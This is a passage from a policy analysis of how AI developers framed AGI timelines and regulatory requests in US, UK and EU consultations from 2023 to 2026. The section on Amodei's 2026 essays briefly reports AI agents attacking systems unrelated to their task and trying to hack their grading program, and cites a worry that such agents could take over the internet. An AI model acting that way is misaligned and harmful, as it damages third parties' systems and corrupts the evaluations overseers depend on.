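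He told Statecraft that many of the comments were very helpful and a small number were extremely useful. But he also said that he had done most of the research for the plan before joining the White House, and that by late April the draft was about 75% similar to the final version. Comments had closed on 15 March, so they could have affected that draft, though he had little time to learn a new subject from them. He has advised people going into such jobs to arrive with well-developed policy ideas.

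From late April, Ball spent about two and a half months working with agencies on the text. He first used AI to simulate the objections they might raise, then sent each agency only the parts that concerned it, partly to stop officials from commenting on everything. The remaining quarter or so of the plan may therefore have come more from civil servants than from companies.

He also learned from some comments that did not change the plan. Groups representing dairy farmers gave him perspectives on AI that he said he would never have considered. He wanted to write a section on agriculture but left it out because he did not have enough proposals he was confident in.

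In June 2026, Ball announced that he was joining OpenAI to lead a new policy team. The move came almost a year after the plan's release and is not evidence that he favoured the company while writing it. The plan contained only a weak substitute for preemption, OpenAI's main legal request.

Ball's most specific example of useful comments was about power for data centres. He said some people had sent concrete, practical proposals that helped him learn the subject quickly, but he did not say who they were.

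## Other US consultations, 2023 to 2026

In 2023, two years before their Action Plan submissions, Anthropic and OpenAI responded to a consultation by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that advises the president on communications policy. Both companies asked for much stricter rules, and neither forecast when AGI would arrive.

NTIA's *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023) gave the public until 12 June to suggest ways of checking that AI systems are lawful, effective and safe. Four days later, NTIA (2023) announced it had received roughly 1,447 comments. Google and Microsoft responded, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, And Anthropic Respond To NTIA’s Call For Accountability*.

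### AI accountability in 2023

Anthropic's 21-page *AI Accountability Policy Comment* (2023) gives no date for any level of AI capability. Anthropic divided some of its ideas into "near-term" and "longer-term" but did not attach years to either. It used the word "timeline" only to say that nobody knew how long it would take to make large models fully interpretable.

Anthropic tied its main request to the size of a training run, not to a year. Its proposals would have worked roughly like this:

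1. A developer planning a run of about 10^26 calculations or more registers it confidentially with its home government. It gives the model's size and type, the expected completion date, a safety plan and the conditions for stopping.
2. Evaluators test the model during training, just after training and before release. They look for abilities such as deceiving people, designing weapons, or copying itself to the internet and earning money there.
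3. If the model exceeds a risk threshold and its safeguards are inadequate, the developer halts deployment and notifies regulators.

It would take 25,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful calculations a second, almost four months to reach 10^26 calculations. Anthropic called computing power an imperfect proxy for danger and wanted to replace it with direct capability tests once good ones existed. It also wanted the government to require outside experts to attack each advanced model before release (red teaming) as soon as enough qualified people were available.

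A rule that takes effect when somebody builds a large enough model doesn't require a forecast of when that will happen. But officials still have to decide how soon to hire staff and develop tests, and Anthropic's filing contained little to help them with that.

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, also used 10^26 as a threshold for developers to report large models to the government. This match is more specific than most of those between the companies' 2025 submissions and the AI Action Plan, but officials could have chosen such a round number independently. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

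By March 2025, Anthropic had added a date for powerful AI and dropped most of its binding requirements. The change of administration probably explains this better than any change in Anthropic's view of the risks.

OpenAI's *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023) does not use the term AGI or give a date for its arrival. OpenAI supported registration and licensing for "future generations of the most highly capable foundation models", meaning general-purpose models that other products can build on. A developer might need a licence to create a model likely to be more capable than those already shown to be safe. To keep the licence, it might have to assess risks before release and meet security standards. OpenAI suggested that companies that rent out computing power could help with enforcement, and compared the proposed licensing to that in air travel, banking and drug manufacturing.

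OpenAI's leaders had been more specific in public a few weeks earlier. In a May 2023 essay, Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and its then chief scientist Ilya Sutskever called it "conceivable" that AI would exceed experts' skill in most domains within ten years (by 2033), as quoted in AI Business' *OpenAI Founders Warn AI ‘Superintelligence’ is Like Nuclear Power*. OpenAI left this forecast out of the filing, although it was an obvious argument, if a weak prediction, for starting work on a licensing system.

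NTIA published its report in March 2024 and recommended that the government require independent evaluations of high-risk AI models.

### Open model weights in 2024

NTIA's next AI consultation concerned models whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI (2024) replied on 27 March and came a little closer to discussing timing. It wrote that scholars disagreed about how likely catastrophic risks from advanced AI were and how soon they might arise, and that "we can't rule them out, nor be certain they're imminent".

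The uncertainty supported much milder recommendations than OpenAI had made nine months earlier. OpenAI no longer called for licensing. It wanted flexible policy and praised the voluntary approach of the new AI Safety Institute. It thought developers should assess catastrophic risks before releasing models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more, whether or not they planned to publish the weights. It wanted to exempt cheaper models because an assessment could take up much of a small developer's budget.

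OpenAI's one confident prediction was that the abilities of the best current models would "eventually" spread widely. It used this to argue for preparing society as well as controlling releases. For example, developers could give operators of critical infrastructure early access to a model to improve their defences, and companies that make DNA to order could screen requests for dangerous sequences. The filing did not say when the abilities would spread, so officials could not tell from it whether these defences had to be ready in two years or twenty.

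Meta gave no date for AGI in the introduction or recommendations of its 48-page reply. It cited an estimate that training the next generation of large language models would cost more than $1 billion "within a few years". Meta used the estimate to argue that developers should be free to decide what to release, since they may not want to give away a model that cost so much.

Meta opposed the kind of computing-power threshold Anthropic had proposed, arguing that computing power is a poor measure of risk over time because falling costs and later fine-tuning could give a much smaller model the same dangerous abilities. Anthropic had acknowledged similar limits in its own proposal but concluded that a rough threshold was better than none. Meta said the government should agree on common standards before writing "hard law", since rules adopted too early would be redundant at best. It also wanted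 proper funding for the AI Safety Institute, federal legislation to prevent a patchwork of state rules, and protection for American companies from foreign governments that might demand their technology.

This argument is sensible if progress is slow enough for standards to keep up. Someone who expected very capable AI within two or three years would worry more about having no rules when it arrived, so the argument depended on a view of timing that Meta did not discuss.

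In July 2024, NTIA recommended that the government monitor open models for signs of danger but not restrict them for now, which suited both Meta and OpenAI.

### Export rules and research strategy in spring 2025

Two further consultations were open while White House staff were drafting the AI Action Plan. Comments on the Diffusion Rule were due on 15 May 2025, but the Commerce Department announced on 13 May that it would rescind the rule, so a company's AGI forecast could have had little effect on it by then.

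The other consultation, on federal AI research, ran from 29 April to 29 May. Officials wanted to rewrite the Biden administration's 2023 research strategy for the next three to five years. The consultation drew 333 responses, according to NITRD's *Comments received in Response To Request for Information*, compared with more than 10,000 for the Action Plan.

An AGI date would matter more to a research strategy than to most policies. If an agency funds a five-year university project to automate some laboratory work and powerful AI arrives in the second year, the project may be obsolete before it is half finished. The agency might have done better to spend the money on access to AI models or on research into controlling them. Anthropic's Action Plan submission gave late 2026 or 2027 as the earliest date, which falls within the first two or three years of the strategy. Officials were also drawing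 on the Action Plan submissions, so they had that forecast whether or not Anthropic sent it again.

### OpenAI's energy letter, October 2025

OpenAI wrote to OSTP again on 27 October 2025, in an eleven-page letter that Lehane (2025) signed. The letter gives the same permission for reuse without attribution that OSTP had required of respondents in March.

In March, OpenAI had written that the American AI sector was approaching AGI. Its October letter mentions AGI only in stating the company's mission, to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and makes no timeline claim, dated or undated. The letter again gives 2030 as China's target for leading the world in AI, and also as the year by which OpenAI hoped to have improved the AI skills of 10 million Americans.

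The forecasts that cover a definite period are about economic growth and labour. OpenAI estimated that the first $1 trillion invested in AI infrastructure could add more than 5% to economic growth over three years. It also estimated that its own building plans for the next five years would need about 20% of the country's existing skilled tradespeople, such as electricians. OpenAI used these estimates to support its requests for tax credits and training, and neither estimate depends on AGI.

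OpenAI mainly asked for a national target of 100 gigawatts of new electricity capacity a year, for the whole economy. It had set no target in March. According to the letter, the United States added 51 gigawatts in 2024 and China added 429, a difference that OpenAI called the "electron gap". Meeting the target would still mean adding less than a quarter of what China added in 2024, so the gap in total capacity would keep widening unless China slowed down a great deal.

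To reach the target, OpenAI proposed:

- wider tax credits, covering transformers, the special steel in them, AI servers and data centres;
- a strategic reserve of copper, aluminium, rare earths and other raw materials, modelled on the one for petroleum;
- federal loans and stronger federal powers to get power lines built, since one line in the Midwest had taken 13 years;
- faster grid connections for data centres that agree to cut their consumption when supply is short.

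OpenAI also wanted CAISI to be the single "front door" through which AI companies deal with the federal government, with more staff, annual reports and regular comparisons of foreign models. As in March, it wanted companies that worked with the government on testing to be exempt from state rules on frontier models. The technical data they shared would be exempt from freedom of information requests. OpenAI was content to let states experiment in areas such as child safety and AI education.

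Some of OpenAI's requests about testing were new and practical. Testing a model's knowledge of chemical or biological weapons can raise export-law problems, because showing sensitive information to a foreign colleague may count as an export. OpenAI asked for a general authorisation to cover such work. It also asked the Justice Department to grant immunity to responsible companies that test, under strict conditions, whether their models will produce child sexual abuse material.

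The administration had already acted on OpenAI's March complaint about the slow approval of cloud services under FedRAMP. By October, OpenAI was praising a faster process called "20X" and asking the Defense Department to adopt something similar. OpenAI had less success with its "front door" proposal, because CAISI's future was in doubt by the following June.

### OpenAI's science letter, December 2025

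OpenAI sent OSTP a ten-page letter on 18 December 2025, *Strengthening American Scientific Innovation with AI* (Park, 2025), with a dated forecast for AI in science but not for AGI. OpenAI called 2026 "the Year of AI and Science" and expected models that year to combine findings from different disciplines, help plan experiments, and finish in hours a round of research that had taken days or weeks.

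This forecast is easier to check than "approaching AGI" because it includes a year and some abilities. It is also modest, since OpenAI's own examples show that part of it had already happened, and the new element was mostly speed. GPT-5 had helped design a cloning method that made one laboratory process 79 times as efficient. It had taken minutes to explain a puzzling change in human immune cells, and had suggested an experiment that confirmed the explanation. It had also supplied an idea that let mathematicians finish a proof, and helped physicists reduce months of fusion analysis to days.

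OpenAI stressed that AI had worked alongside scientists in these cases and had not replaced them. Its forecast was therefore very different from Anthropic's in March, which was about systems that could do such work independently for days or weeks. Yet OpenAI said its newest model, GPT-5.2, already performed "at or near the level of highly trained specialists" in scientific and mathematical reasoning. It cited scores above 93% on a test of doctoral-level science and above 40% on problems that challenge professional mathematicians.

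OpenAI used the forecast to support its request for a National Frontier AI Access Allocation, under which the government would give researchers at universities, national laboratories and non-profits large amounts of time on advanced AI systems, much as it allocates time on telescopes and supercomputers. OpenAI argued that few researchers had enough access to develop new methods or find out where the models were unreliable.

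In the letter, OpenAI also asked for a permanent national computing resource for academics, more federal data in machine-readable form, graduate fellowships, a corps of AI trainers, and priority zones for data centres. It presented these measures as a way to make 2026, then two weeks away, the Year of AI and Science. Agencies might have arranged some access to models within the year, but new school curricula, data centres and acts of Congress would have taken much longer.

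### The companies' plans before autumn 2026

In 2026, the companies' leaders made their largest requests in essays and at the White House. By then, Anthropic's public wording on dates had become looser. In his January essay, Amodei gave an estimate of one to two years for powerful AI but added that it "could also be considerably further out". In August, Anthropic's *Policy* page gave the period as "the next few years" and described systems smarter than Nobel Prize winners in "many" fields, rather than "most" as in the 2025 submission.

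In June, Amodei began *Policy on the AI Exponential* with past progress, writing that in four years models had gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. He complained that political institutions move too slowly for such a technology, which is true whether or not anyone can predict the year powerful AI will arrive.

Altman and Hassabis published plans at about the same time as Amodei. According to *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026), all three wanted independent experts to test frontier models before release, and a single US-led body to set standards and restrict access to the most dangerous models. They disagreed about how much power the government should have. Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block a release, as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft.

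### Amodei's proposal to slow down

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) called for developers to improve their models more slowly. One reason was that, since about the summer, AI had been advancing much faster because it was helping to build its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The other was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a group of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them.

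His plan had three parts:

- each frontier developer gives outside evaluators the kind of continuing access that employees have, which Anthropic promised to do at once;
- developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult;
- democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify it.

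On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier generally. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Amodei also suggested letting the government block training runs as well as releases.

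The two essays mention a number of time periods, but these are not dates for the arrival of powerful AI:

| Period | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| 6–12 months | Time until a badly behaved group of agents could be capable of taking over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers |
| "An extra year or two" | Time that slowing down might gain before models reach critical levels of capability |
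| 5–10 years | Time in which AI could cure most major diseases |
| 60–90 days | Proposed wait before a developer may use a new model to build the next one |
| Six weeks | Anthropic's own delay in starting to train its next model |

The estimate of 6 to 12 months, which ends in September 2027 at the latest, is the main reason his requests are urgent. It is a worry about what a particular kind of system "could" do, so it commits him to little, but it is more useful to an official than a date for AGI because it describes a specific danger to prepare for. Like the registry in Anthropic's 2023 filing, the proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would apply whenever a developer finished a new model, so it doesn't depend on a forecast.

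Much of the plan had appeared in that filing. In 2023, Anthropic suggested temporarily placing auditors inside companies, asked regulators to clarify how far competitors could cooperate on safety without breaking antitrust law, and proposed stopping the deployment of models that were too dangerous. Amodei went further in 2026 and asked for limits on the pace of development. He wrote that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks.

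### The September accord and OpenAI's memo

On 29 September, between Amodei's two essays, President Trump and the leaders of several companies signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the signatories as Amodei, Brockman, Huang, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk. Each company agreed to set up strong internal controls, have an independent auditor check them, and form a board committee to review the results.

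The president called the accord "morally binding" and planned a committee of about ten people to oversee it. According to the text, it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time", which sets no deadline. The steps are ordinary corporate governance measures that a company could adopt without any view on when AGI will arrive.

The accord's title refers to superintelligence, a word that does not appear in the AI Action Plan. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that the president had told agencies to write "super intelligence" wherever they would have written "artificial intelligence". The term may therefore mean no more than AI in general, and the title is probably not an official forecast of superintelligence.

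OpenAI published a proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day as Amodei's second essay. In it, Altman and Brockman argued for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". They wanted the limits to change over time and developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. Their phrase about timing, "as we look ahead to superintelligence", is as open-ended as "approaches AGI" in the March 2025 filing.

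The thresholds resemble the licensing system OpenAI supported in 2023, when it suggested that a developer might need permission to build anything more capable than models already known to be safe. OpenAI dropped that idea from its 2024 filing and in 2025 asked for exemptions from state safety laws.

Capability relative to people is difficult to measure. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title as the memo, noted that OpenAI refers to perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of ten means the model is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing between ten equally likely ones. Regulators could measure perplexity precisely, but they could not tell directly from a score whether a model could outwit the people supervising it. Downes thought the proposal amounted to having no limits.

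Hassabis was more cautious that day, endorsing a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep AI under human control. Two days later, VandeHei and Allen pointed out that there had been no new law in the eleven weeks since Amodei's first essay.

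## UK consultations and parliamentary calls for evidence

In July 2023, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee opened an inquiry into large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT. The committee asked AI companies for a forecast, which the White House never did. UK Parliament's *Large language models* page gives 5 September as the deadline for written evidence.

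The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's inquiry report, *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), reprints the call for evidence, whose first question was "How will large language models develop over the next three years?" The committee acknowledged the "inherent uncertainty" of such forecasts and asked what could be done to improve confidence in them.

This was a parliamentary inquiry and not a government consultation, so the committee could recommend policies to ministers but could not make them.

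The call for evidence did not mention AGI, and a company could answer every question without making a timeline claim. But it gave companies a much better opportunity to make one than OSTP's RFI did. The three-year period from the deadline ended in September 2026, shortly before the earliest date that Anthropic later gave for powerful AI. Anthropic is not on the committee's list of witnesses, which covers written and oral evidence.

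### Forecasts for the next three years

OpenAI was due to appear before the committee on 21 November 2023, four days after its board dismissed Sam Altman, but nobody from the company was available. In written evidence dated 5 December, OpenAI answered questions that differed slightly from the published ones and were probably those prepared for the hearing. The first question was how the next generation of models would develop over three years and what would drive "future capability leaps beyond that".

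OpenAI replied that future models, "including near-future models", would be significantly more capable than current ones. It also expected them to be more flexible, accessible and tailored to each user, and to work more with voice and images. It did not address what would drive progress beyond three years, although its leaders had published a ten-year forecast in May.

OpenAI's prediction is firmly worded but hard to test. It includes no measure of capability, so almost any improvement would satisfy it. OpenAI mentioned AGI only when stating its mission. It also said it took seriously the risks of systems up to "the furthest reaches of superintelligence", but gave no date for AGI or superintelligence.

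Other developers answered similar questions in person before the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee. The committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) for 14 November records testimony from Meta and Microsoft, and its *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) for 21 November records testimony from Google DeepMind and the German developer Aleph Alpha.

| Developer | Evidence | Main expectations for roughly the next three years |
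|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Written | More capable, flexible and accessible models, tailored to the user |
| Google DeepMind | Oral | Models that handle text, audio, images, video and code |
| Meta | Oral | More efficient models, more languages, and understanding of images |
| Microsoft | Oral | More capable frontier models, more kinds of input and output, and better safety testing |
| Aleph Alpha | Oral | Models that use software tools, and agents built around them |

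None of these answers included a date for AGI. Several of the forecasts were fairly safe, since they extended work the companies had already started. OpenAI pointed out that people could already talk to ChatGPT, and Meta's witness, Rob Sherman, said the company had just released technology for understanding images.

Google DeepMind's Zoubin Ghahramani came closest to explaining why progress might speed up. He said that models were becoming more valuable to software engineers as they got better at understanding code, and that this "generally accelerates technology development", but he did not say by how much.

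Google, Microsoft and Meta sent written evidence too. In its chapter on future trends, the committee cited Google and Microsoft on the weaknesses of current models, such as inventing plausible but false answers and struggling with multi-step tasks. It also cited Google on connecting models to tools such as calculators and email. The most precise forecasts in the chapter come from Epoch, a group that researches AI trends. Epoch expected that within three years a leading model would cost between $600 million and $3 billion to develop, and developers would use up the high-quality public text available for training.

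### What the developers asked Parliament for

OpenAI asked for more international coordination, more investment in the science of measuring what frontier models can do, and safety testing by independent experts. It supported the UK's new AI Safety Institute. It suggested that better tests would help officials decide which systems needed "heightened safety obligations", but did not specify the obligations.

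OpenAI's evidence to the Lords did not mention licensing, which the company had supported in its comment to NTIA six months earlier. OpenAI had therefore already adopted the milder tone of its 2024 NTIA filing, at least for a British audience.

The committee also asked OpenAI how credible a catastrophe was and whether there were warning signs for the next generation of models. OpenAI gave no probability but described its voluntary commitments, a new internal team called Preparedness, and a $10 million research fund set up by an industry group. It agreed that measuring dangerous capabilities was essential and said the science was still "nascent".

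Jonas Andrulis, Aleph Alpha's chief executive, said that models had already done things that some of the best researchers thought impossible, and that nobody was completely sure everything was under control. If experts had been surprised that often, it would have been hard to defend either a confident date for AGI or a confident claim that it was far away.

Microsoft's witness, Owen Larter, wanted separate rules for applications, the models underneath them and the computing infrastructure. He urged careful thought before anyone openly released the next generation of models. Google made a similar point about powerful open models in its written evidence. Meta defended open release, saying it gives small businesses and researchers access to models they could not afford to build, though Sherman accepted that it was sometimes the wrong choice.

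Ghahramani hoped the AI Safety Institute would be "up and running quickly". When a committee member pressed him on how soon companies and the government needed to agree on safety standards, he gave no deadline.

### The committee's conclusions and the government's reply

The committee published its report on 2 February 2024. It judged that leaps beyond the best models of the day were possible within three years, and that increasingly capable open models were highly likely to spread. It saw a "realistic possibility" of unexpected, game-changing advances in solving real-world problems. It also thought developers might use AI to automate some of their work building AI, which could speed up parts of the process significantly. It cited outside research for that forecast, not evidence from the companies.

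These forecasts are more useful to an official than OpenAI's because the committee varied its wording with its confidence. The committee defined a catastrophe as more than 1,000 UK deaths and tens of billions in financial damage. It thought one unlikely within three years but could not rule it out. It called concerns about a threat to human life worldwide "exaggerated" and thought the government had focused too narrowly on AI safety.

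The committee recommended mandatory tests for high-risk, high-impact models and wrote that relying on voluntary safety promises from a few firms "would be naïve". OpenAI had asked for better tests, but not for a law requiring them.

The committee also worried that large developers might use warnings about distant dangers to win rules that kept competitors out. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had made this argument in its evidence, warning against a "government-protected cartel" justified by speculative claims of risk. A company predicting AGI by 2027 might therefore have looked self-serving. That may be one reason OpenAI gave no date, though nothing in its evidence confirms this.

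The government replied on 17 April 2024, about two weeks after the usual two-month period ended. Donelan (2024), the technology secretary, agreed that large language models would bring change comparable to the invention of the internet. The comparison doesn't indicate when that change would happen. Stowell (2024), the chair, replied that she was pleased the government accepted the committee's assessment of the "stakes, trends and overarching approach".

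OpenAI told the Lords Communications Committee that it would be "impossible" to train leading models without copyrighted material, because copyright covers nearly every kind of human expression, including blog posts and forum messages. The committee was more sympathetic to creators and wanted the government to settle the copyright dispute, with new legislation if necessary. In UK Parliament's *Lords Communications Committee publishes government response to Large Language Model report*, Stowell called the government's work on copyright "inadequate and deteriorating".

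### The 2023 white paper

The Lords had also asked whether the government's AI white paper of March 2023 dealt adequately with large language models. That paper opened a separate government consultation. It proposed broad principles for AI, which existing regulators would apply using their current powers.

Ministers largely kept to this plan. They responded to the consultation in February 2024, and the UK Government (2024) summarised the result as a "pro-innovation approach" in a letter in May. *Governance of AI*, a House of Commons committee report, also found that the government had confirmed that it intended to rely on principles.

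The Lords committee supported the overall approach but said the government was too slow to give regulators what they needed. It wanted some regulators to have the power to investigate and impose sanctions, and it wanted a legal review of who is liable when AI causes harm.

The plan did not depend on a forecast for AGI. Regulators can apply broad principles to whatever systems appear, which helps when nobody knows what will appear or when. The weakness is that regulators without enough staff or powers would have had little time to catch up if AI as capable as Anthropic later described had arrived within three years.

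### OpenAI's response on copyright

The copyright dispute became a consultation of its own, which ran from 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *TDM and training AI models*. It concerned text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material, which includes training AI models. UK law already allowed this for non-commercial research if the researcher had lawful access to the work. The government set out four options:

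- Option 0: leave the law as it was;
- Option 1: require developers to get a licence in all cases;
- Option 2: create a broad exception for data mining, so that developers would not need permission;
- Option 3: create an exception but let copyright owners opt out, with rules on transparency.

The government preferred Option 3, while OpenAI wanted Option 2.

OpenAI's *UK AI and Copyright Consultation Summary* (2025), which includes its full response, defines AGI as "AI that's at least as smart as a person". This definition is vague because "smart" has no agreed measure. OpenAI gives no date for AGI, and its case for Option 2 does not rely on AGI. It filed the response on the last day of the consultation, sixteen days before its letter to the White House, which did not define the term.

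OpenAI's main argument was that companies invest in expensive infrastructure where the law clearly supports AI development. It gave the example of Stargate, its plan to invest $500 billion in the United States, and wrote that American copyright exceptions, including fair use, had made such investment possible. The exceptions may have helped, but where companies build data centres also depends on access to cheap electricity, land and chips, so Stargate is weak evidence of what changing British copyright law would achieve.

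OpenAI cited China as the reason for urgency in Washington, but with British ministers it mainly cited the chance to overtake the EU. It described the EU's opt-out system as confusing for both developers and copyright owners, and said the UK could become "the AI capital of Europe" by choosing simpler rules.

OpenAI proposed that Option 2 require developers to obtain works lawfully, use the copies only for training, and take reasonable steps to stop models from producing infringing material. It suggested a separate law against unauthorised digital replicas of artists' voices and likenesses. It opposed collective licensing and any requirement to list individual works used in training.

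OpenAI also argued that an opt-out would mostly help the largest technology companies, which already own a lot of data and can afford licences for more. It described itself as a medium-sized "challenger", although it had just announced a $500 billion project.

Timing matters to one of OpenAI's arguments. The company wrote that technical standards for opting out could take years to develop and that developers could not yet make a model forget what it had learned, so it wanted any opt-out to apply only to future training. If AGI were only a few years away, developers might have trained the most valuable models before the opt-out worked. A near date would have strengthened the copyright owners' case for acting quickly, so OpenAI had little reason to give one.

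### Google's response on copyright

Google (2025) summarised its response in a letter of 2 April to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee and had asked for details. The letter does not mention AGI. Its only forecast is that AI could be worth up to £400 billion to the UK by 2030, an estimate from Google's own report. Like OpenAI, Google argued that clear copyright law would attract investment.

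Google called Option 2 the most competitive choice but asked for a modified Option 3. Under this version, copyright owners could opt out of data mining in general, but a new exception would cover commercial research. The letter does not define commercial research. If the term included developing a new model, the exception could remove much of the control the opt-out was meant to give copyright owners.

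The two companies disagreed about whether opting out already works. Websites can use a robots.txt file to tell automated programs which pages to avoid. Google lets publishers add an instruction, Google-Extended, that keeps their pages out of training for its Gemini models without affecting their place in search results. Google said publishers of all sizes understood the system, and cited research from Oxford's Reuters Institute finding that nearly a quarter of news publishers blocked its AI crawler and half blocked OpenAI's.

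OpenAI said in its response to the consultation that no machine-readable standard yet worked at scale for AI training. Robots.txt applies to websites and their pages, so a photographer cannot use it to protect a picture on somebody else's site. Google's figures show only that many news publishers can block crawlers.

Like OpenAI, Google opposed detailed disclosure of training data. It said the information could help attackers and reveal trade secrets, and that nobody could keep an accurate summary of a constantly changing web. In January 2026 a Google executive, Roxanne Carter, told the Lords committee that the company did not think it should pay to train on freely available content (Tobitt, 2026, *Google IP boss*).

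### The outcome of the copyright consultation

Few respondents agreed with either company. *UK Government's report on copyright and AI*, by the law firm RPC, puts support for stronger copyright at 81% and support for an exception with an opt-out at 3%. *Government publishes progress report on copyright and AI*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, puts support for the broad exception OpenAI wanted at 0.5%.

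These figures are a poor guide to public opinion. Creators and their industries sent a large share of the responses, and many people used or adapted template letters, according to the UK Government's *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence*. Technology companies mostly preferred Options 3 and 2. Officials read every response individually, but the consultation was not a vote, so ministers could have chosen an unpopular option.

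The UK Government's *Copyright and artificial intelligence impact assessment* no longer has a preferred option and puts no monetary value on the costs and benefits of any option. It explains that the evidence and the international context are "evolving rapidly". The government used rapid change as a reason to wait, while companies often cite the pace of AI as a reason for governments to act soon.

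Neither OpenAI nor Google got the exception it requested. RPC expects the next stage to focus on transparency, technical standards and possible new protections against digital replicas. OpenAI had suggested similar protections, but performers had strong reasons of their own to want them.

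## EU consultations on the AI Act and AI policy

Google and Meta cited rapid change mainly as a reason for the EU to loosen or drop rules it had already passed. Most of those rules are in the AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates uses of AI according to their risk. It also places duties on developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. Neither Google's response to the European Commission nor Meta's argument against the AI Act gives a date for AGI.

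A limited search found responses from only these two frontier developers and none from OpenAI, Anthropic or Mistral. It did not cover Microsoft or the Commission's "Have your say" portal, so any of these four companies may have filed a response.

| Consultation | Period | Responses found |
|---|---|---|
| Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Seven weeks to 18 September 2024 | None |
| Guidelines on the general-purpose rules | Spring 2025 | None |
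| Apply AI Strategy | 9 April to 4 June 2025 | None |
| Cloud and AI Development Act | From 9 April 2025 | None |
| Digital Omnibus | To 14 October 2025 | Google, Meta |
| Digital Fitness Check | To March 2026 | Meta |

### The questionnaire on the Code of Practice

The AI Act describes developers' duties in general terms, and the Code of Practice explains how to meet them. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025) describes the Code as a way to help companies comply while outside bodies write technical standards.

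The European Commission collected views on the Code through an online form, which the Greek digital rights group Homo Digitalis (2024) published with its own answers. The Commission received almost 430 submissions, according to its *Industry, academia and civil society contribute to the work* (2024).

Multiple-choice answers leave out most of what a reader needs to judge a forecast. If companies were asked how often officials should review the Code, a developer that expects AGI in 2027 might tick "every year", but so might one that expects it in 2045 and wants the Code kept up to date. Their answers would not show what either company means by AGI, how confident it is, or whether its AGI timeline affected its choice. A text box would help only if the company used it to explain these points.

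The Commission does not always publish individual answers. In a 2025 consultation on high-risk AI, it planned to publish aggregated results without quoting respondents directly, according to a copy of the form from AFME, a trade body for banks. It also kept answers to its survey on the Code's first draft confidential, although it said the final Code should reflect the submissions "as far as possible". ACT (2024), a trade group for app developers, published its own answers anyway, and frontier developers could have done the same.

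### Forecasts in the final Code

The Commission published the Code in July 2025, about three months later than planned. Without the frontier developers' answers, nobody outside the process can trace their recommendations into it. But the Code's chapter on safety and security does require forecasts. A developer that signs up to the chapter has to:

1. divide each major risk into tiers, based largely on what a model can do;
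2. describe the safeguards it would need at each tier;
3. estimate when it will have a model above the highest tier it has reached so far;
4. explain the assumptions and uncertainties behind the estimate.

The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution. It does not have to include a date for AGI, because a tier might describe a model that can help a novice make a biological weapon, and such a model could arrive years before AGI.

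These forecasts go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Developers can publish summaries of their safety plans instead of the full text, so the public may never see the dates.

*General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice*, a project page with a chronology of the drafts, reports that by 30 July 2025 Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and Anthropic had committed to signing the Code, while Meta had refused. OpenAI's *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* made the company's signature conditional on approval by the AI Board, which represents the member states. In March, OpenAI and Google had given the White House no date for AGI, but by signing the Code they agreed to give a European regulator dated forecasts of dangerous capabilities. It isn't clear whether any developer had asked for this requirement.

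OpenAI had earlier given European officials its usual definition of AGI, without saying when AGI might arrive, in a paper stamped 11 May 2023 and held in the Commission's files (OpenAI (2023)). The paper, which was not a response to any of the consultations above, describes how OpenAI released products with tight restrictions and gradually loosened them. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, reported that the company was pressing officials to weaken the draft AI Act while publicly calling for stronger safeguards.

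### Google and the computing threshold

Fast progress can support opposite recommendations. Anthropic, which expected dramatic advances within two to four years, had told the White House to prepare tests. Google and Meta told the Commission that fast progress makes fixed technical rules obsolete.

The companies mainly objected to the AI Act's threshold for "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its developer used more than 10^25 calculations to train it, and this brings extra duties to test the model and reduce its dangers. Google's *Call for evidence Digital Omnibus* (2025) called the threshold outdated. The paper is unsigned, but the company lists it in the German parliament's lobby register, under Google Germany's *Plädoyer für die Vereinfachung bestehender Digitalgesetze auf europäischer Ebene* (2024), as a document it sent to members of parliament on 23 October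 2025.

Google argued that the threshold would increasingly cover models that were no longer among the best, while missing capable models trained more efficiently. It proposed raising it to 10^26, the level Anthropic had suggested to US officials in 2023. It also wanted the Commission to explore how to identify smaller models that perform as well as those above the new threshold.

Google told the White House in March that the computing power needed for training had historically doubled every six months. At that rate it grows tenfold in about 20 months, so a threshold of 10^26 set in October 2025 would be as outdated by mid-2027 as the old threshold was when Google complained about it.

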